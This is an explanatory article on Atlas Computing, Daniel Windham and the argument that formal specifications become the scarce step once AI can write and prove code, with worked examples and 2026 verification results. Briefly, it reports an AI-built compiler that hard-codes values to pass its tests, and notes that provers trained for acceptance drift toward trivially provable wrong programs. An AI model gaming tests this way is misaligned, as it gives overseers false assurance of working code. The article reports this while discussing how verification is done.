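# Daniel Windham on specification as the bottleneck for trustworthy AI-written code

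## Daniel Windham, Atlas Computing and the terms of the argument

Once AI can write a program and prove mathematically that it meets its requirements, the hard part of making trustworthy software is stating those requirements correctly. People should then focus on checking the stated requirements, called the formal specification, and put much less effort into reading code. Daniel Windham, chief technology officer of the nonprofit Atlas Computing, has worked on tools designed around this idea. Evan Miyazono, the organisation's founder and chief executive, has done much of the public writing about it.

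When the two began in late 2023, "once AI can" was a bet, and it now looks like a fairly good one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. People who verify software for a living have also started to describe the problem as Atlas Computing does. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling.

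### Windham's work, and who wrote what

Windham came to the subject from designing programming tools. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds part of Atlas Computing's work, gives a short biography in *Daniel Windham*. It lists jobs on programming environments and human-computer interaction at the MIT Media Lab, Y Combinator Research (a nonprofit lab that grew out of the startup accelerator) and Coda, which makes documents that double as small applications. Windham then co-led software development and usability for STITCHES, a toolchain from DARPA, the US military's research agency. STITCHES lets separately built military systems with incompatible message formats exchange data. Engineers describe each system's interface and how its messages translate into another's, and the toolchain generates the connecting software from those descriptions, so nobody has to rebuild the systems around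 a common standard.

This background is relevant because, if the thesis is right, the step that remains hard is one people do at a screen, in a notation most of them find difficult to read.

Windham's first title at Atlas Computing was software lead. Miyazono and Windham were still the only staff in April 2024, when Miyazono (2024) introduced the organisation on the forum LessWrong in *Announcing Atlas Computing*. The Schmidt Sciences biography gives a later title, chief technology officer, but it is hard to tell whether that is current. The biography's text is identical to a copy from August 2025, and only the name of the grant programme above it has changed. *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2025), a newsletter to supporters, listed Windham for a February 2025 meeting of the Safety Critical Rust Consortium, a group concerned with using the Rust programming language where failures are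 dangerous. The next four issues, the last of which is Miyazono's *Atlas Computing updates* of February 2026, don't mention Windham. That is weak evidence about Windham's job, so chief technology officer remains the last documented title.

Windham's own words on the thesis are scarce, and the two sources described here report work without giving an argument. The biography directly connects Windham with one project, a partnership with Miyazono on an AI tool for "generating, reviewing, and validating formal specifications for computer code". In July 2024 Miyazono's *Atlas Computing updates* announced a report on AI tools for formal methods, prepared with Shaowei Lin of the Topos Institute, a mathematical research nonprofit, and added that "Daniel and Shaowei" would spend the rest of the year building prototypes from it.

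The argument appears in texts that are either signed by Miyazono or unsigned. The closest statement of it is on an unsigned event page, Atlas Computing's *Symposium on AI-assisted Formal Specifications at ICSE 2025*, written for a software engineering conference in Ottawa. According to the page, testing and human review will struggle to keep up with AI-generated code. Automated techniques scale better, but they need a formal specification to check the code against, so it becomes more important to write specifications and make sure they match what people meant. Atlas Computing offered the last step as a hypothesis, that engineers and subject experts need help to generate and review specifications. Miyazono's *Atlas Computing updates* of April 2025 reported that the organisation had postponed its planned event on formal methods and AI beside the conference in order to organise something bigger.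 It did hold a meeting there on verifying Rust programs, Atlas Computing's *Symposium on Formal Methods for RUST at ICSE 2025*. Crediting Windham with any particular sentence of the argument would be guesswork. The record does support saying that Windham led the software work of an organisation that made this argument in public, and shares with Miyazono the project that came out of it.

### The founding idea

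Atlas Computing formed in October 2023 and had raised nearly $1 million by the following April, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Protocol Labs. Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono* records that Miyazono had previously led research at Protocol Labs. Under the plan in Atlas Computing's announcement, a user, who may be a person or an institution, writes a specification listing at least the baseline safety requirements, and examines it with tools that don't use machine learning. A separate AI system proposes a solution with evidence that the solution meets the specification, and a program then checks the evidence automatically. Miyazono contrasted this with ordinary use of general-purpose AI, where a person reviews the output by hand, if anyone reviews it at all.

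Much of the argument depends on the checker being a "non-learned" program, one that follows fixed rules written by its programmers rather than behaviour learned from training data. A learned checker could have the same blind spots as the system it checks, or accept a persuasive but wrong answer. With a fixed checker, the AI can be quite unreliable, even hostile, because a bad proposal fails the check and wastes only some computing time. But the checker enforces only what somebody wrote down, so it can't catch violations of a requirement that the specification leaves out.

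Atlas Computing compared the scheme with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. In Miyazono's analogy, humans act as legislators under Constitutional AI, but the laws are so nuanced and subjective that a language model has to serve as executive and judge. Specifications would add a minimum set of objective requirements for an ordinary program to enforce. The two methods could therefore be used together, and Atlas Computing presented its own as compatible with existing alignment work.

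This work belongs to a wider research programme called guaranteed safe AI. The organisers of the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit, which Miyazono helped to run in San Francisco in March 2025, describe three components: a world model that people can audit, a specification of which states of that world are safe, and a verifier that supplies a proof certificate that the AI's output satisfies the specification in the world model. The best-known effort is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency that uses systems such as the British electricity grid as test cases. A proof about a grid depends on a model of generators, weather and demand, and is only as reliable as that model. Ordinary software is easier to model, because its "world" is mostly the definition of how the programming language executes, which people wrote and can state exactly. The specification is therefore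 the part most exposed to error.

Atlas Computing set out to work in two domains, software and biochemistry. In biochemistry, it hoped to organise a competition in forecasting toxicity, modelled on the contests that drove progress in predicting protein structures. It hoped that a list of biological activity measures could serve as a specification language for molecules. Miyazono's *Atlas Computing updates* of February 2024 already described this plan as "on the back burner", and the work on software went ahead.

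Within software, the emphasis also moved. In spring 2024 it was on security. In the abstract for a talk that May on the joint roadmap, *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis* (2024), Lin stated the thesis that formal verification is the best available protection against attacks by people or by AI. By October, in Miyazono's *Q4 kickoff update* (2024), the question for the first prototype was the narrower one of whether software developers can easily write and debug formal specifications with AI help. A grant for generating and validating specifications followed in early 2025, and Atlas Computing's public accounts show $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences since that February, out of a total of about $2.07 million raised. Atlas is small by the standards of AI research, and its output of roadmaps, prototypes and meetings is correspondingly small.

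In August 2025 Atlas Computing broadened its focus beyond specifications, announcing a new strategy of listing neglected problems related to powerful AI and making it easier for specialists to start on them. Miyazono had also become a research fellow at another nonprofit, Convergent Research, and expected much of the formal verification work to continue there. By February 2026 Atlas Computing was recruiting people to build new organisations for what it called an "AI Resilient future". It still listed formal methods among its activities, but it had made the case for specifications mainly in 2024 and early 2025.

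### Specification, implementation, test and proof

A very small function is enough to show what the terms mean. It takes a list of numbers and returns the largest.

```
def largest(xs):
    m = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m
```

This code is the implementation, which gives the steps for getting the answer. It stores the first number as the largest so far, checks each of the rest, and replaces the stored number whenever the one being checked is larger.

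A formal specification leaves the method open and states what must be true. It usually has two parts. The precondition is what must hold of the input before the function runs; here, the list *xs* has at least one element, since otherwise there is no first number to take. The postcondition is what must hold of the output afterwards. Here it has two clauses:

- *m* is an element of *xs*;
- for every element *x* of *xs*, *x* ≤ *m*.

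The precondition and postcondition form a contract under which the function must satisfy the postcondition whenever the caller satisfies the precondition. An empty list violates the precondition, so the contract doesn't restrict what the function does when given one.

A test runs the code on a particular input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, `largest([3, 9, 4])` should return 9. Suppose a programmer had started *m* at 0 and looped over the whole list. This version passes that test and every other test in which at least one number is zero or above, which may well be every test the programmer thinks of. But on the list [−5, −2] it returns 0, which is not in the list. Property-based testing, which checks a general rule on many generated inputs, would probably catch the mistake if the generator produces some all-negative lists.

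A proof covers every permitted input at once. The proof for the correct version shows that after the function has looked at the first *k* numbers, *m* is one of them and none of them exceeds *m*. This is true for *k* = 1 because *m* is the first number. If the claim holds for *k*, it also holds after the next number, *x*. When *x* > *m*, the function sets *m* to *x*, which is in the list and is larger than everything before it. When *x* ≤ *m*, *m* stays the same and the claim still holds. The loop ends when *k* reaches the length of the list, and the claim is then the postcondition. The argument fails at the first step for the faulty version, because 0 need not be in the list.

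Formal verification means producing such a proof in a form that a computer can check. Atlas Computing's two-page briefing, *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, describes formally verified software as the software, the specifications and the proofs connecting them. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), by the developers of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, explains that verification covers all possible cases, not just the ones someone included in a test. The proof checker, the program that accepts or rejects the proof, is the purest form of the "non-learned" check in the founding plan. It can be small, and its result doesn't depend on whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

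Without the first clause of the postcondition, the specification requires only that no element exceed *m*. A function that returns the largest number plus one would meet it. An AI could write that function and prove that it meets the specification, and the proof checker would be right to accept the proof. The mistake is in the specification, and only someone who knows what the function is for can recognise it. In *Atlas Computing updates* (April 2025), Miyazono distinguishes verification, which ensures that the code meets the specification, from validation, which ensures that the specification is correct.

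Specification elicitation means getting the decisions a specification needs from people, documents or old code. For example, "return the largest number" doesn't cover an empty list, so somebody has to ask what should happen then. An error message might suit the client better than a precondition. Autoformalization means having a machine translate the resulting English into symbols.

### What counts as a specification

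Specialists use the word "specification" much more loosely than this. In September 2025, researchers in software engineering and formal methods spent a week on the subject at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Chechik, Kang and colleagues report in *Specification Engineering* that the participants did not agree on what a specification is. Some thought it was a particular kind of document describing a program's expected behaviour, while others thought nearly any software artefact could be one, including code. The participants gave up on a definition and instead discussed properties that a specification may have, such as being formal, readable or easy to modify.

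One working group there compared three uses of the word "specification". In "vibe coding", where a person keeps prompting an AI until the result seems acceptable, the specification is the history of prompts and feedback. For a component that is a trained AI model, it may be a list of examples. In traditional code contracts, it is a complete logical statement, like the one for `largest`.

The thesis about AI-written code needs something close to the third use. Advice to review specifications instead of code would be meaningless if code counted as a specification, and a proof checker can't check code against a chat history. Here, a formal specification states what a program must do in a mathematical language, so that a computer can check the code against it. This rules out a good deal of software for now. At the seminar, Matthew Dwyer of the University of Virginia pointed out how hard it is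 to write a precondition for a system that takes in camera images or lidar, because nobody has a formula for "a picture of a road".

However, the definition does not require a specification to be complete. "*m* is an element of *xs*" is a formal specification on its own, but a poor description of finding the largest number. Similarly, Claude proved security properties for Anthropic's 123 libraries, but a library can have those properties and still compute the wrong answer.

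## Why cheap proof would leave the specification as the scarce step

Put in order, the argument Atlas Computing made has four premises:

1. AI makes code cheap to write.
2. AI makes proofs cheap too, because a proof checker gives an exact pass or fail, which a model can search against and train on.
3. A proof moves trust from the code to the specification. People who have the proof don't need to read the code, but they do need the specification to be right.
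4. No proof can show that a specification matches what people want.

If all four are true, human effort collects at the specification, since that is the one step the proof checker can't settle.

Few people would now dispute that code has become cheap. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura, who created the programming language and proof checker Lean, describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. But the compiler hard-codes values to pass its tests, so cheap code is not yet trustworthy. The argument's other premises need more support.

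### One sorting function, three specifications

Suppose a client wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, so that [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3, 3]. The obvious specification is that no element of the output is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The proof takes one line, because an empty list has no neighbouring elements that could be out of order.

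The client might then add that the output must contain the same set of values as the input. That rules out the empty list, but a set doesn't record repetition. The set of values in [3, 1, 3] is {1, 3}, so [1, 3] still passes, and a program that sorts the list and removes duplicates is provably correct. If the numbers were payments, the program would delete one of two equal payments.

What the client needed was a clause about counting. The full postcondition is:

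- *out*[*i*] ≤ *out*[*i* + 1] for every neighbouring pair in the output;
- every value occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input.

For [3, 1, 3], only [1, 3, 3] meets both clauses, and every other list of numbers likewise has exactly one right answer.

As with `largest`, the proof checker would be right to accept each of these programs, and a more powerful AI prover doesn't help. If anything, training a model to get proofs accepted pushes it towards writing a program that returns the empty list, since that is the easiest to prove. Even the good specification may be inadequate for a different purpose. If the client sorts customer records by age, both clauses allow customers of the same age to appear in any order, and only the client knows whether that matters.

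*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes real mistakes of this kind in security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. A post-quantum encoder was correct for only one set of parameters, and a transposed key derivation passed every check. The proofs were valid, but nobody had specified the properties that the code violated.

### What a proof used to cost, and what it costs now

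Events could most easily have refuted the claim that proofs become cheap. Atlas Computing's briefing cites an estimate that verified code in one project cost about twice as much as a comparable unverified system. Other projects seem to have needed far more effort. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) describes seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). It had 8,700 lines of C as of 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for every line of code. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has been in development for roughly 20 years, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). The Atlas estimate may look lower partly because its baseline was already high, since critical software is expensive even without proofs.

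Kleppmann argues that at such prices most developers were right to skip verification, because the bugs would cost less than the proofs and users bear much of the cost of bugs.

Eric Drexler's *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* explains why AI should change this. Unlike most work that people give to AI, code with proofs can be checked against an exact criterion, so writing it can become a reinforcement learning task, like winning at Go but with unlimited backtracking. Each pair of code and proof that the checker accepts is then clean training data for the next model.

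Early results were encouraging but uneven. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications and kept 10,868 for experiments after quality checks. Shaowei Lin, a co-author, had worked on Atlas Computing's roadmap. Given a specification, a model had to write both the program and the proof, usually with five attempts and the checker's error messages after each failure. Models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. The mix of tasks differed between languages, and so did the amount of work required. In Dafny and Verus an automatic solver does much of the reasoning, while in Lean the model had to construct the proof. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny code, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

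Most of those tasks involved a single function. *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* (Ehrenborg, 2026) presented a harder set from curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library that thousands of projects use. Some of its functions take a human expert days to verify. GPT-5-mini, a small model by the standards of the time, reproduced 17 of 65 Lean proofs.

Later results in 2026 have made those numbers outdated. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports using AI agents to verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, including building the verification framework, and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus machine rental. The theorem covers the compiled kernel, byte for byte, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is rough. The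 seL4 team proved its kernel against a complete abstract specification, which the xv6 theorem doesn't attempt, but the verified seL4 runs on one processor core while xv6 runs on several at once. Even allowing for these differences, the reduction in effort is large.

Other results support this. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof for 123 open-source libraries, in a project Anthropic carried out with the verification company Theorem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof covering an entire Linux program as it runs on the processor design found in most PCs. AI models worked on that proof under expert guidance.

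### From theorems to software that changes

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a complete, machine-checked Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. But the theorem itself is one sentence long and hasn't changed since about 1637. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it, and a comparison program confirmed that Claude had proved that statement. A company that wants a verified payroll system has no comparable formal statement to start from, and its requirements will change next year.

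Specialists disagree about how much proving software correct differs from proving mathematical theorems. De Moura holds that verifying software is mathematics and takes the same reasoning. Ehrenborg cautioned that the techniques behind the best mathematical proofs can't be directly applied to software. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) give a reason in *Vero*: proofs about software depend on data types, side effects and definitions that also have to run.

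Ye and colleagues also measured the difficulty. They built 43 small projects from real code, each with several modules, and asked agents to write every function and prove every specification. The strongest agent completed 27 projects but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. Agents tended to work on each specification separately when they needed a shared set of lemmas (intermediate results), and a rewrite that helped in one module sometimes broke proofs in another. These results are from August 2026, and the xv6 proof suggests that a persistent team with expert direction can get much further than a benchmark run.

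Changes to code used to be a particular problem for verification. According to a June 2026 presentation from the Lean project, minor edits to a program broke its proofs in Microsoft's earlier work with an automatic solver. The presentation contrasts this with SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, where engineers keep optimising the Rust code and the proofs adapt. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the xv6 kernel 26 times during their project, and each update disturbed many proofs because any change moves addresses throughout the compiled file. The median repair took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts from a person. The longest took 12.2 hours, and in that case the source code had gained a new check, so the specification had to change too.

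That is good evidence for the thesis, and the same project provides more. The slowest part was revising specifications that turned out to be too weak. Agents were good at proofs once the specifications were clear, but poor at inventing abstractions. For the file system, the agents wrote specifications in terms of raw disk blocks and got stuck until the two researchers made them reason about files and directories instead.

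However, most of this effort went into internal specifications, which state what the parts of the kernel can assume about one another. Nobody has to trust these, because a mistake that matters will make the final proof fail. The xv6 project therefore shows that specifying was hard, but much of the difficulty came from supporting the proof rather than from stating what users want, which is the problem Atlas Computing had in mind.

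Both kinds of difficulty arise in the top-level theorem, where the project nearly missed a flaw. At one point, its theorem about surviving a crash assumed that every reboot starts with a fresh copy of the original disk, which made the guarantee worthless. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it and learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the work was finished. The proof checker had not flagged the assumption because it checks only that a proof establishes the theorem as stated.

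### What else a proof leaves open

A proof about a program is also a proof about a model of the machine that runs it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official formal description of RISC-V processors and found a bug in it. They then ran 77 tests on an emulator and on hardware implementations and found 35 discrepancies with their overall machine model, several of which they had to fix. A model can also omit physical effects. Drexler's example is RowHammer, an attack that corrupts memory by exploiting electrical effects between neighbouring cells. A proof that assumes ideal memory cannot rule out this attack.

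The code around a verified program can also fail. De Moura describes how Claude translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, for inputs under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a later test in which an AI agent ran the result on more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code beneath every Lean program. It also crashed the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, using a 156-byte file that listed an enormous size for its contents.

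The zlib theorem also has a gap, because it doesn't require the output to be any smaller. Two functions that leave the data unchanged would satisfy it, since applying both returns the original. The team behind the xv6 theorem points out a similar gap in theirs, which limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything. They ran the system to make sure that it does. The xv6 theorem also doesn't guarantee that one process can't spy on another.

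Finally, the proof checker is software too, so it can have flaws. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding flaws in Lean's checker, and links to two accounts of such flaws from August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so a false proof would have to pass all of them. Claude wrote one of these and proved it consistent, under heavy human supervision. The original checker verified that proof, which is a little circular but much better than nothing.

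A false proof may get past the user more easily than past the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny false proof that exploited a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code. Lean displayed the proof as correct, but anyone who looked at its list of assumptions could have caught the problem, because the list included an extra one, trust in the compiler. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Xena, a blog on Lean for mathematicians, accordingly advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code.

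These risks differ from a bad specification because thousands of programs share a processor model or a proof checker. One repair therefore helps all of them, while a specification of one company's payroll rules has to be made correct separately.

### Where the bottleneck goes

Kleppmann reached nearly the same thesis in December 2025, apparently independently, since he wrote that he hadn't seen this angle discussed. He was less worried than Atlas Computing about the remaining step, defining the specification correctly. He thought that writing a specification was far quicker than writing a proof by hand, and that AI could help. He expected the eventual limit to be cultural, because developers would have to notice that verification had become practical.

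Drexler's essay is less independent, since it refers readers to Atlas Computing's roadmap for details. It probably dates from mid-2024, because it mentions fresh excitement about Claude Sonnet 3.5. Drexler uses the phrase "specification bottleneck" but argues that much of the bottleneck can be avoided. Nobody wants a program to crash or let intruders in, so one specification of such properties can be used almost everywhere, and Drexler puts the human effort at approximately nil. Replacing existing software may also need little new specification. New functions need the most specification work, because people have to decide what they want.

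The security properties that Claude proved for the 123 libraries in 2026 are mostly ones that everyone wants, so the largest demonstration that proof can be easy came from an area where specification is unusually easy too. It gives little evidence about what happens when every program needs its own specification.

Others see a different bottleneck. De Moura agrees that specification becomes the core engineering work, but expects progress to depend on the proof platform. The speaker in Topos Institute's *APAS-VERUS* (2026), who used AI to write and verify 121 variants of textbook algorithms, says the bottleneck is now the time it takes to review code and proofs. If people still feel they must read the proofs, then in practice they aren't relying on the specification alone, even if logically they could.

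The four premises don't settle this disagreement. They establish that a proof can't determine what should be proved, but not that deciding this takes a lot of work or that people must do most of it themselves. Both depend on how much tools can help with writing and checking specifications.

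## Eliciting and checking specifications: the tools Atlas Computing proposed and built

Atlas Computing built tools to find out how much they could help with specifications. Its newsletters from July 2024 to April 2025 describe a roadmap, a plan for a first prototype, and a grant-funded project called the Specification IDE. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a program in which developers write, run and debug code, and this one was for specifications. The newsletters announce no finished product or results from users, so the best evidence on whether such tools work comes from other groups.

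### From a roadmap to a prototype

Atlas Computing prepared the roadmap report with Shaowei Lin. Miyazono announced it in July 2024 as a "soft launch", paid for by Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That September, *Safety by Shared Synthesis* (Lin, 2024) presented it as a way to spread formal verification through critical infrastructure in years instead of decades. In "shared synthesis", people and tools build the specification, the program and the proof together. This differs slightly from Atlas Computing's founding plan, in which a person finishes the specification and an AI system does the rest. The xv6 project later worked much more like Lin's version, since its researchers kept revising specifications as the proofs progressed.

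Atlas Computing listed four kinds of tool in its two-page briefing on the same subject. In terms of inputs and outputs, they are:

| Tool | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Specification generator | A description in ordinary language | A formal specification |
| Specification explorer | One or more formal specifications | Explanations, comparisons, edge cases and suggested improvements |
| Program synthesiser | A formal specification | A program, with little or no human input |
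| Prover | A program and its specification | A proof, or other evidence, that the program meets the specification |

The briefing adds that the specification is the thing to keep, because the synthesiser can use it to produce a new program when a library that the old one relies on changes. Lin also wanted the synthesiser to produce code that is "correct by construction", meaning that a tool derives it from the specification in steps that each preserve correctness. The abstract of *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis* favours this over code that a language model writes one token at a time and somebody checks afterwards. The 2026 results came from generating code with a language model and using a proof checker to reject the failures.

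Atlas Computing worked on specification first. In October 2024, Miyazono announced its first prototype, InterAgent, as a test of usability for developers. It was to start from Aeneas, a framework that translates Rust programs into the languages of proof checkers such as Lean and Coq.

The translation makes ordinary code easier to reason about. Suppose a Rust function subtracts a withdrawal from a stored balance. It changes the balance in place, so the same name stands for different numbers at different times. Aeneas can turn this code into a mathematical function that takes the old balance and the amount, and returns either a new balance or a failure. A developer can then state in Lean, and try to prove, that for every amount no larger than the old balance, the result is the old balance minus the amount.

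This was a sensible way to test usability, because the developers could keep working in a language they knew. But the code came before the specification, and a person or AI who writes a specification while looking at existing code can easily end up describing what the code does, including its mistakes.

Atlas Computing seems to have taken the usability question seriously, since it had hired a product lead, Bogdan Stanciu, that August to make sure the tools solved real users' problems. However, it didn't mention InterAgent in its later newsletters or report there whether developers found specifications easy to write.

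### The grant and the Specification IDE

The Schmidt Sciences grant narrowed the work to cryptography. Miyazono wrote in March 2025 that Atlas Computing would prototype tools for turning natural-language descriptions of cryptography into formal specifications, and hoped to try the same framework later on other kinds of policy.

Cryptography is a good place to start because a published standard usually describes an algorithm in detailed prose and formulas, and often comes with test vectors, which are sample inputs with their official outputs. A tool can check a draft specification against these vectors. Cryptography is also an unusually easy case, because a committee has already debated what the algorithm should do. Success there would be strong evidence that autoformalization works, but little evidence that specification elicitation does, since the people involved in elicitation may not have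 made up their minds.

Atlas Computing hired Jason Gross for the ten months of the grant, but Gross left early. By April, Miyazono reported that the organisation had "spun out" Gross to pursue more ambitious autoformalization projects. These projects probably became Theorem, the company that later worked with Anthropic on the 123 libraries. The timing fits, and *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a newsletter on LessWrong, reports that "Jason and Rajashree" had launched Theorem.

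Alexandre Rademaker and Lin joined the Specification IDE part-time, Lin only briefly. The Beneficial AI Foundation also joined the project as a partner. Atlas Computing would generate and validate specifications, and the foundation would verify code against them. This division is reasonable if the thesis is correct, because the two jobs need different skills. But proof attempts often expose bad specifications, as they did for xv6, so the people doing the proofs would need to report problems to Atlas Computing quickly.

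Atlas Computing's newsletters of August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026 no longer mention the Specification IDE. The August one does link to a post by Miyazono imagining a workflow in which engineers specify software and may never see its code. Schmidt Sciences' page on Windham still says that Atlas Computing "will design and develop" the tool. The omissions don't prove that Atlas Computing dropped the project, because it sent Schmidt Sciences separate monthly reports and promised demos on its blog and GitHub. But it announced no release that outsiders could judge.

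Rademaker's work continued. In February 2026 Miyazono described Rademaker as technical lead of CSLib, a project to express the concepts of an undergraduate computer science degree in Lean, and reported a new project to formalize Amazon Web Services' library for arithmetic on very large integers. A library of definitions is less visible than an IDE but might help as much. If specialists have already agreed on a formal definition of a graph or a sorted list, someone writing a specification can refer to it by name, and the reviewer has one less definition to check.

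### From a sentence to a specification

A specification tool has to do more than translate natural language into formulas. Burns, Elbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code*, a workshop report from the Computing Research Association, warn that meaning gets lost between ambiguous natural language and software. A fluent translation can hide the loss, because the formula looks precise whichever meaning it expresses.

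Here is an invented example. A bank asks for a cash machine that lets each customer withdraw "at most 500 a day". This has at least two reasonable formal readings:

- **Calendar day:** for every date, the customer's withdrawals on that date add up to at most 500.
- **Rolling day:** for every moment, the customer's withdrawals in the 24 hours up to that moment add up to at most 500.

Suppose a customer withdraws 400 at 23:50 on Monday and asks for another 400 at 00:10 on Tuesday. The machine should pay under the calendar reading, because the total for each date is 400, but refuse under the rolling reading, because the total is 800 within twenty minutes. An AI could write a program for either reading and prove it correct.

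A useful tool would work in a loop. It gathers what the bank has said, writes the plausible formal readings, and searches for a case on which they disagree. An automatic solver can do that search, since "allowed by one formula and forbidden by the other" is itself a formula. The tool then describes the case in ordinary language, so a bank manager who knows no logic can decide whether the second withdrawal should go through. The tool discards the reading that conflicts with the manager's answer and repeats the search with those that remain.

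The search can also find cases that few people would think of. The rolling rule is stricter on a normal day, but the day the clocks go back lasts 25 hours. Withdrawals of 400 at 00:10 and 400 at 23:50 on that date are 24 hours and 40 minutes apart, so the rolling rule allows both and the calendar rule forbids the second.

A few well-chosen questions can be enough. With 16 candidate readings, four yes-or-no questions that each eliminate half would leave one. This assumes that the right reading is among the 16. If the bank meant the limit to cover both cards on a joint account, but every candidate counts withdrawals separately for each card, the tool won't ask about joint accounts because all the candidates treat them the same way. The manager might also say that the bank's day ends at 4 a.m., which would make both original readings wrong and require the tool to write new ones.

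In *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications*, Miyazono asked whether there was another way to show people the consequences of a specification. A tool might sort the states that a program can reach into labelled clusters, in the hope that intended and unintended behaviour fall into different ones. A person would then judge perhaps a dozen clusters instead of millions of states. This may be difficult. In the cash machine example, two withdrawals either side of midnight look much like two ordinary withdrawals, so a clustering method could easily put them together. Asking people about cases where two readings disagree identifies the cases that matter directly, but somebody has to think of both readings first.

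### Checking a specification against examples

Once there is a draft specification, the tool must test it. The basic method is to collect inputs with outputs known to be correct, then alter the outputs to make them wrong. The specification should accept the correct outputs and reject the altered ones.

Each half of the test catches a different mistake. Suppose the draft requires withdrawals in any 24 hours to total *less than* 500. If a customer who has withdrawn nothing asks for 500, the correct output is to pay. The draft rejects this output, so it is too strict. Now suppose the draft requires only that the total never exceed 500. It accepts every correct output, but if the tool changes "pay 100" to "refuse 100" for a customer who has withdrawn nothing, the draft accepts that too. A machine that never paid anyone would satisfy this draft, just as an empty list satisfied the first sorting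 specification. The draft needs another clause specifying when the machine must pay.

Shuvendu Lahiri and colleagues at Microsoft have worked on this problem for several years under the name "user-intent formalization". Microsoft Research's *Trusted AI Assisted Programming* lists several resulting tools, including nl2postcond, which generates postconditions from natural language, and TiCoder, which uses tests interactively to clarify what a user wants before settling on code. A third, 3DGen, produces verified parsers from the documents that define internet standards, similar to what Atlas Computing planned to do for cryptography.

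The Microsoft group also uses program verifiers to test specifications symbolically, because a computer can't always evaluate a specification directly. For example, the rolling rule applies to "every moment", and there are infinitely many moments to check. A verifier can instead try to prove that a particular list of withdrawals obeys or breaks the rule.

Property-based testing generates the examples in bulk. Sergey (2026), in *Proofs and Intuitions*, a blog on formal verification, calls it unreasonably effective for validating formal specifications. The cash machine example partly shows why. Suppose a generator picks one random time on Monday, one on Tuesday, and two random amounts up to 500. The withdrawals are less than 24 hours apart half the time, and they total more than 500 half the time, so about one pair in four distinguishes the calendar reading from the rolling one, even if nobody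 thought to test withdrawals around midnight.

The clock-change case is much rarer. A generator that picks a random date and two random moments on it has to hit the day the clocks go back (1 in 365), two moments more than 24 hours apart (1 in 625 on that 25-hour day) and a total above 500 (1 in 2). That happens about once in 456,000 pairs. But generated tests take little compute, and a run of 105 million inputs, the number an AI agent tried on the zlib translation, would hit the case about 230 times.

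All of these methods depend on knowing the correct outputs. Test vectors provide them for cryptography. For a replacement system, the old program can provide them, though its bugs may make some of them wrong. If a language model writes both the specification and the examples, it may misread the request the same way in both, and the two will then agree despite the error. An altered output may also be as good as the original, as when two customers of the same age are swapped in a list sorted by age, so a specification that accepts it isn't necessarily weak.

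### If AI writes the specifications too

Proofs were scarce until AI made them easy to produce, so it is natural to expect the same of specifications. Kleppmann thought AI could help write them, and Drexler argued in *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* that much of the bottleneck was avoidable. If that is right, the shortage of specifications that Atlas Computing identified was about to end.

For single functions, the evidence mostly supports the objection. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes Verina, a benchmark of 189 Lean programming tasks that scores code, specifications and proofs separately. In mid-2025, proof was by far the hardest step for the best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini. With one attempt at each task, it wrote correct code for 61.4% of them, sound and complete specifications (roughly, ones that accept the right outputs and no others) for 51.0%, and successful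 proofs for 3.6%.

A later method running on Claude Opus 4.5 reached 86.6% on Verina's specification task. It splits the description into separate requirements and writes tests for each one. When a test fails, it traces the failure to a requirement and repairs only the clause responsible. This is close to the loop described above, except that a model does the person's work. The comparison with o4-mini isn't exact, because o4-mini had one attempt and the later method could revise its answers, as a real tool would.

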